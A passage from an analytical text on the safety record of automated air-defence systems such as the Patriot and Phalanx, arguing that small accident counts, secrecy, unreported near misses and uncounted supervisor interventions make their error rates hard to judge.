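Eleven engagements are also too few to give a reliable error rate. With two mistakes in 11 engagements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The figure covers only occasions when the Patriot fired, so it does not measure the risk to a friendly aircraft on an ordinary flight. Calculating that risk would require the number of aircraft that passed the batteries safely.

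The number of Phalanx engagements is unknown, as is the time each gun has spent in automatic mode. A low number of accidents over 40 years is weaker evidence of safety if the guns were on standby or in manual mode for most of that time. Watts and Bode warn that many technical capabilities are secret. Manufacturers and defence ministries also have little reason to publish failed tests.

Near misses rarely become public. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with the Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, but they are anecdotal and include no numbers. One near miss from March 2003, between the two fatal accidents, is known because the pilot of an American F-16 noticed that a Patriot radar had locked on to the aircraft and attacked the battery.

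Accidents that supervisors prevent are even harder to count, because there is no wreckage or inquiry when an operator stops a gun from firing at a friendly helicopter. The number of accidents on the public record therefore doesn't show how effective supervisors are. Two accidents in ten years could mean that they caught 200 other mistakes, or that the machine made only two and they caught neither.
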